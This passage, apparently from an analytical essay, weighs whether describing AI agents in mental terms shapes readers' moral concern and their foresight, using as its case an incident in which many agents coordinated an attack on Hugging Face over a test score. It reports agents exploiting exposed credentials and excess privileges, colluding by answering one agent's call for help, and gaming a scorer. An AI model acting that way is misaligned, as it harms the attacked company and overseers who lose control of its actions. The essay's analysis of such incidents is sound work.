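Some people responded to the incident with moral concern. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". Another asked, partly out of concern for AI welfare, whether agents near the end of their budgets had written about dread. But these readers were discussing the investigators' report and its excerpts from the agents' messages, not Patel's essay, and they belonged to a forum where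 people already take such questions seriously. A journalist who quoted the messages but avoided every mental word might have prompted the same concern.

Many people attribute experience to chatbots without prompting from journalists. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often attributed more experience to it. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. A direct test would show readers descriptions like those of Inie and colleagues but ask about experience and rights instead of trust. It should also test each phrase separately, since "giddy with excitement" might change readers' views even if "believed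 that the scorer would fail it" did not.

### Whether avoiding the words costs foresight

The opposing side also makes an empirical claim. Goedecke compares the view that AI agents are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without grasping their meaning, with the view that they are broadly human-like. Both views fit the agents' hacking of Hugging Face, but Goedecke thinks only the second would lead anyone to expect that they would form a hierarchy, help with tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, and sometimes argue or refuse to cooperate. Predicting agents' behaviour this way doesn't require them to be conscious, since people also predict what companies will do by what they "want".

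The argument is a good reply to people who think that, because AI has no mind, there is little to fear from it. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described and rejected a version of this view, that agents have no agency and so are nothing to worry about. An agent can do the same damage whether or not the word "agency" applies to it.

Goedecke's list is weak evidence about foresight, however, because Goedecke compiled it afterwards. It cites a 2009 essay that arguably anticipated agents that coordinate and sacrifice themselves, and a 2025 podcast that mocked the idea of working agents. Anyone could pick successes and failures from either side, and Goedecke admits that the comparison is partly unfair. Being willing to use mental words did not guarantee foresight either. One of the outside investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's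 *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Human comparisons can also mislead forecasters. Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, using human words to predict a system's behaviour, from strong anthropomorphism, expecting the system to resemble people in every respect. Someone who holds the strong view might conclude that AI agents wouldn't attack a company over a test score because no sensible person would.

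The security sceptics could anticipate trouble without a theory of what agents want. Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects* summarises their view that the incident was an ordinary failure involving poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. An engineer can use that description to identify which weaknesses to fix, but it is less useful for predicting that one agent would leave a request for help and that hundreds of others, working on separate tasks, would answer it.

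Researchers could test whether mental language helps people foresee what AI agents will do, without waiting for the next incident. They would describe a planned experiment with new agents to two groups of forecasters, using belief and goal words for one group and only technical terms for the other. Both groups would predict what the agents will do, and the researchers would then run the agents and compare how accurate the predictions were. OpenAI may have had a problem with foresight in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board but the leaders who handled the later security response didn't know what it meant. What the company has published doesn't show whether different words in that team's report would have helped.
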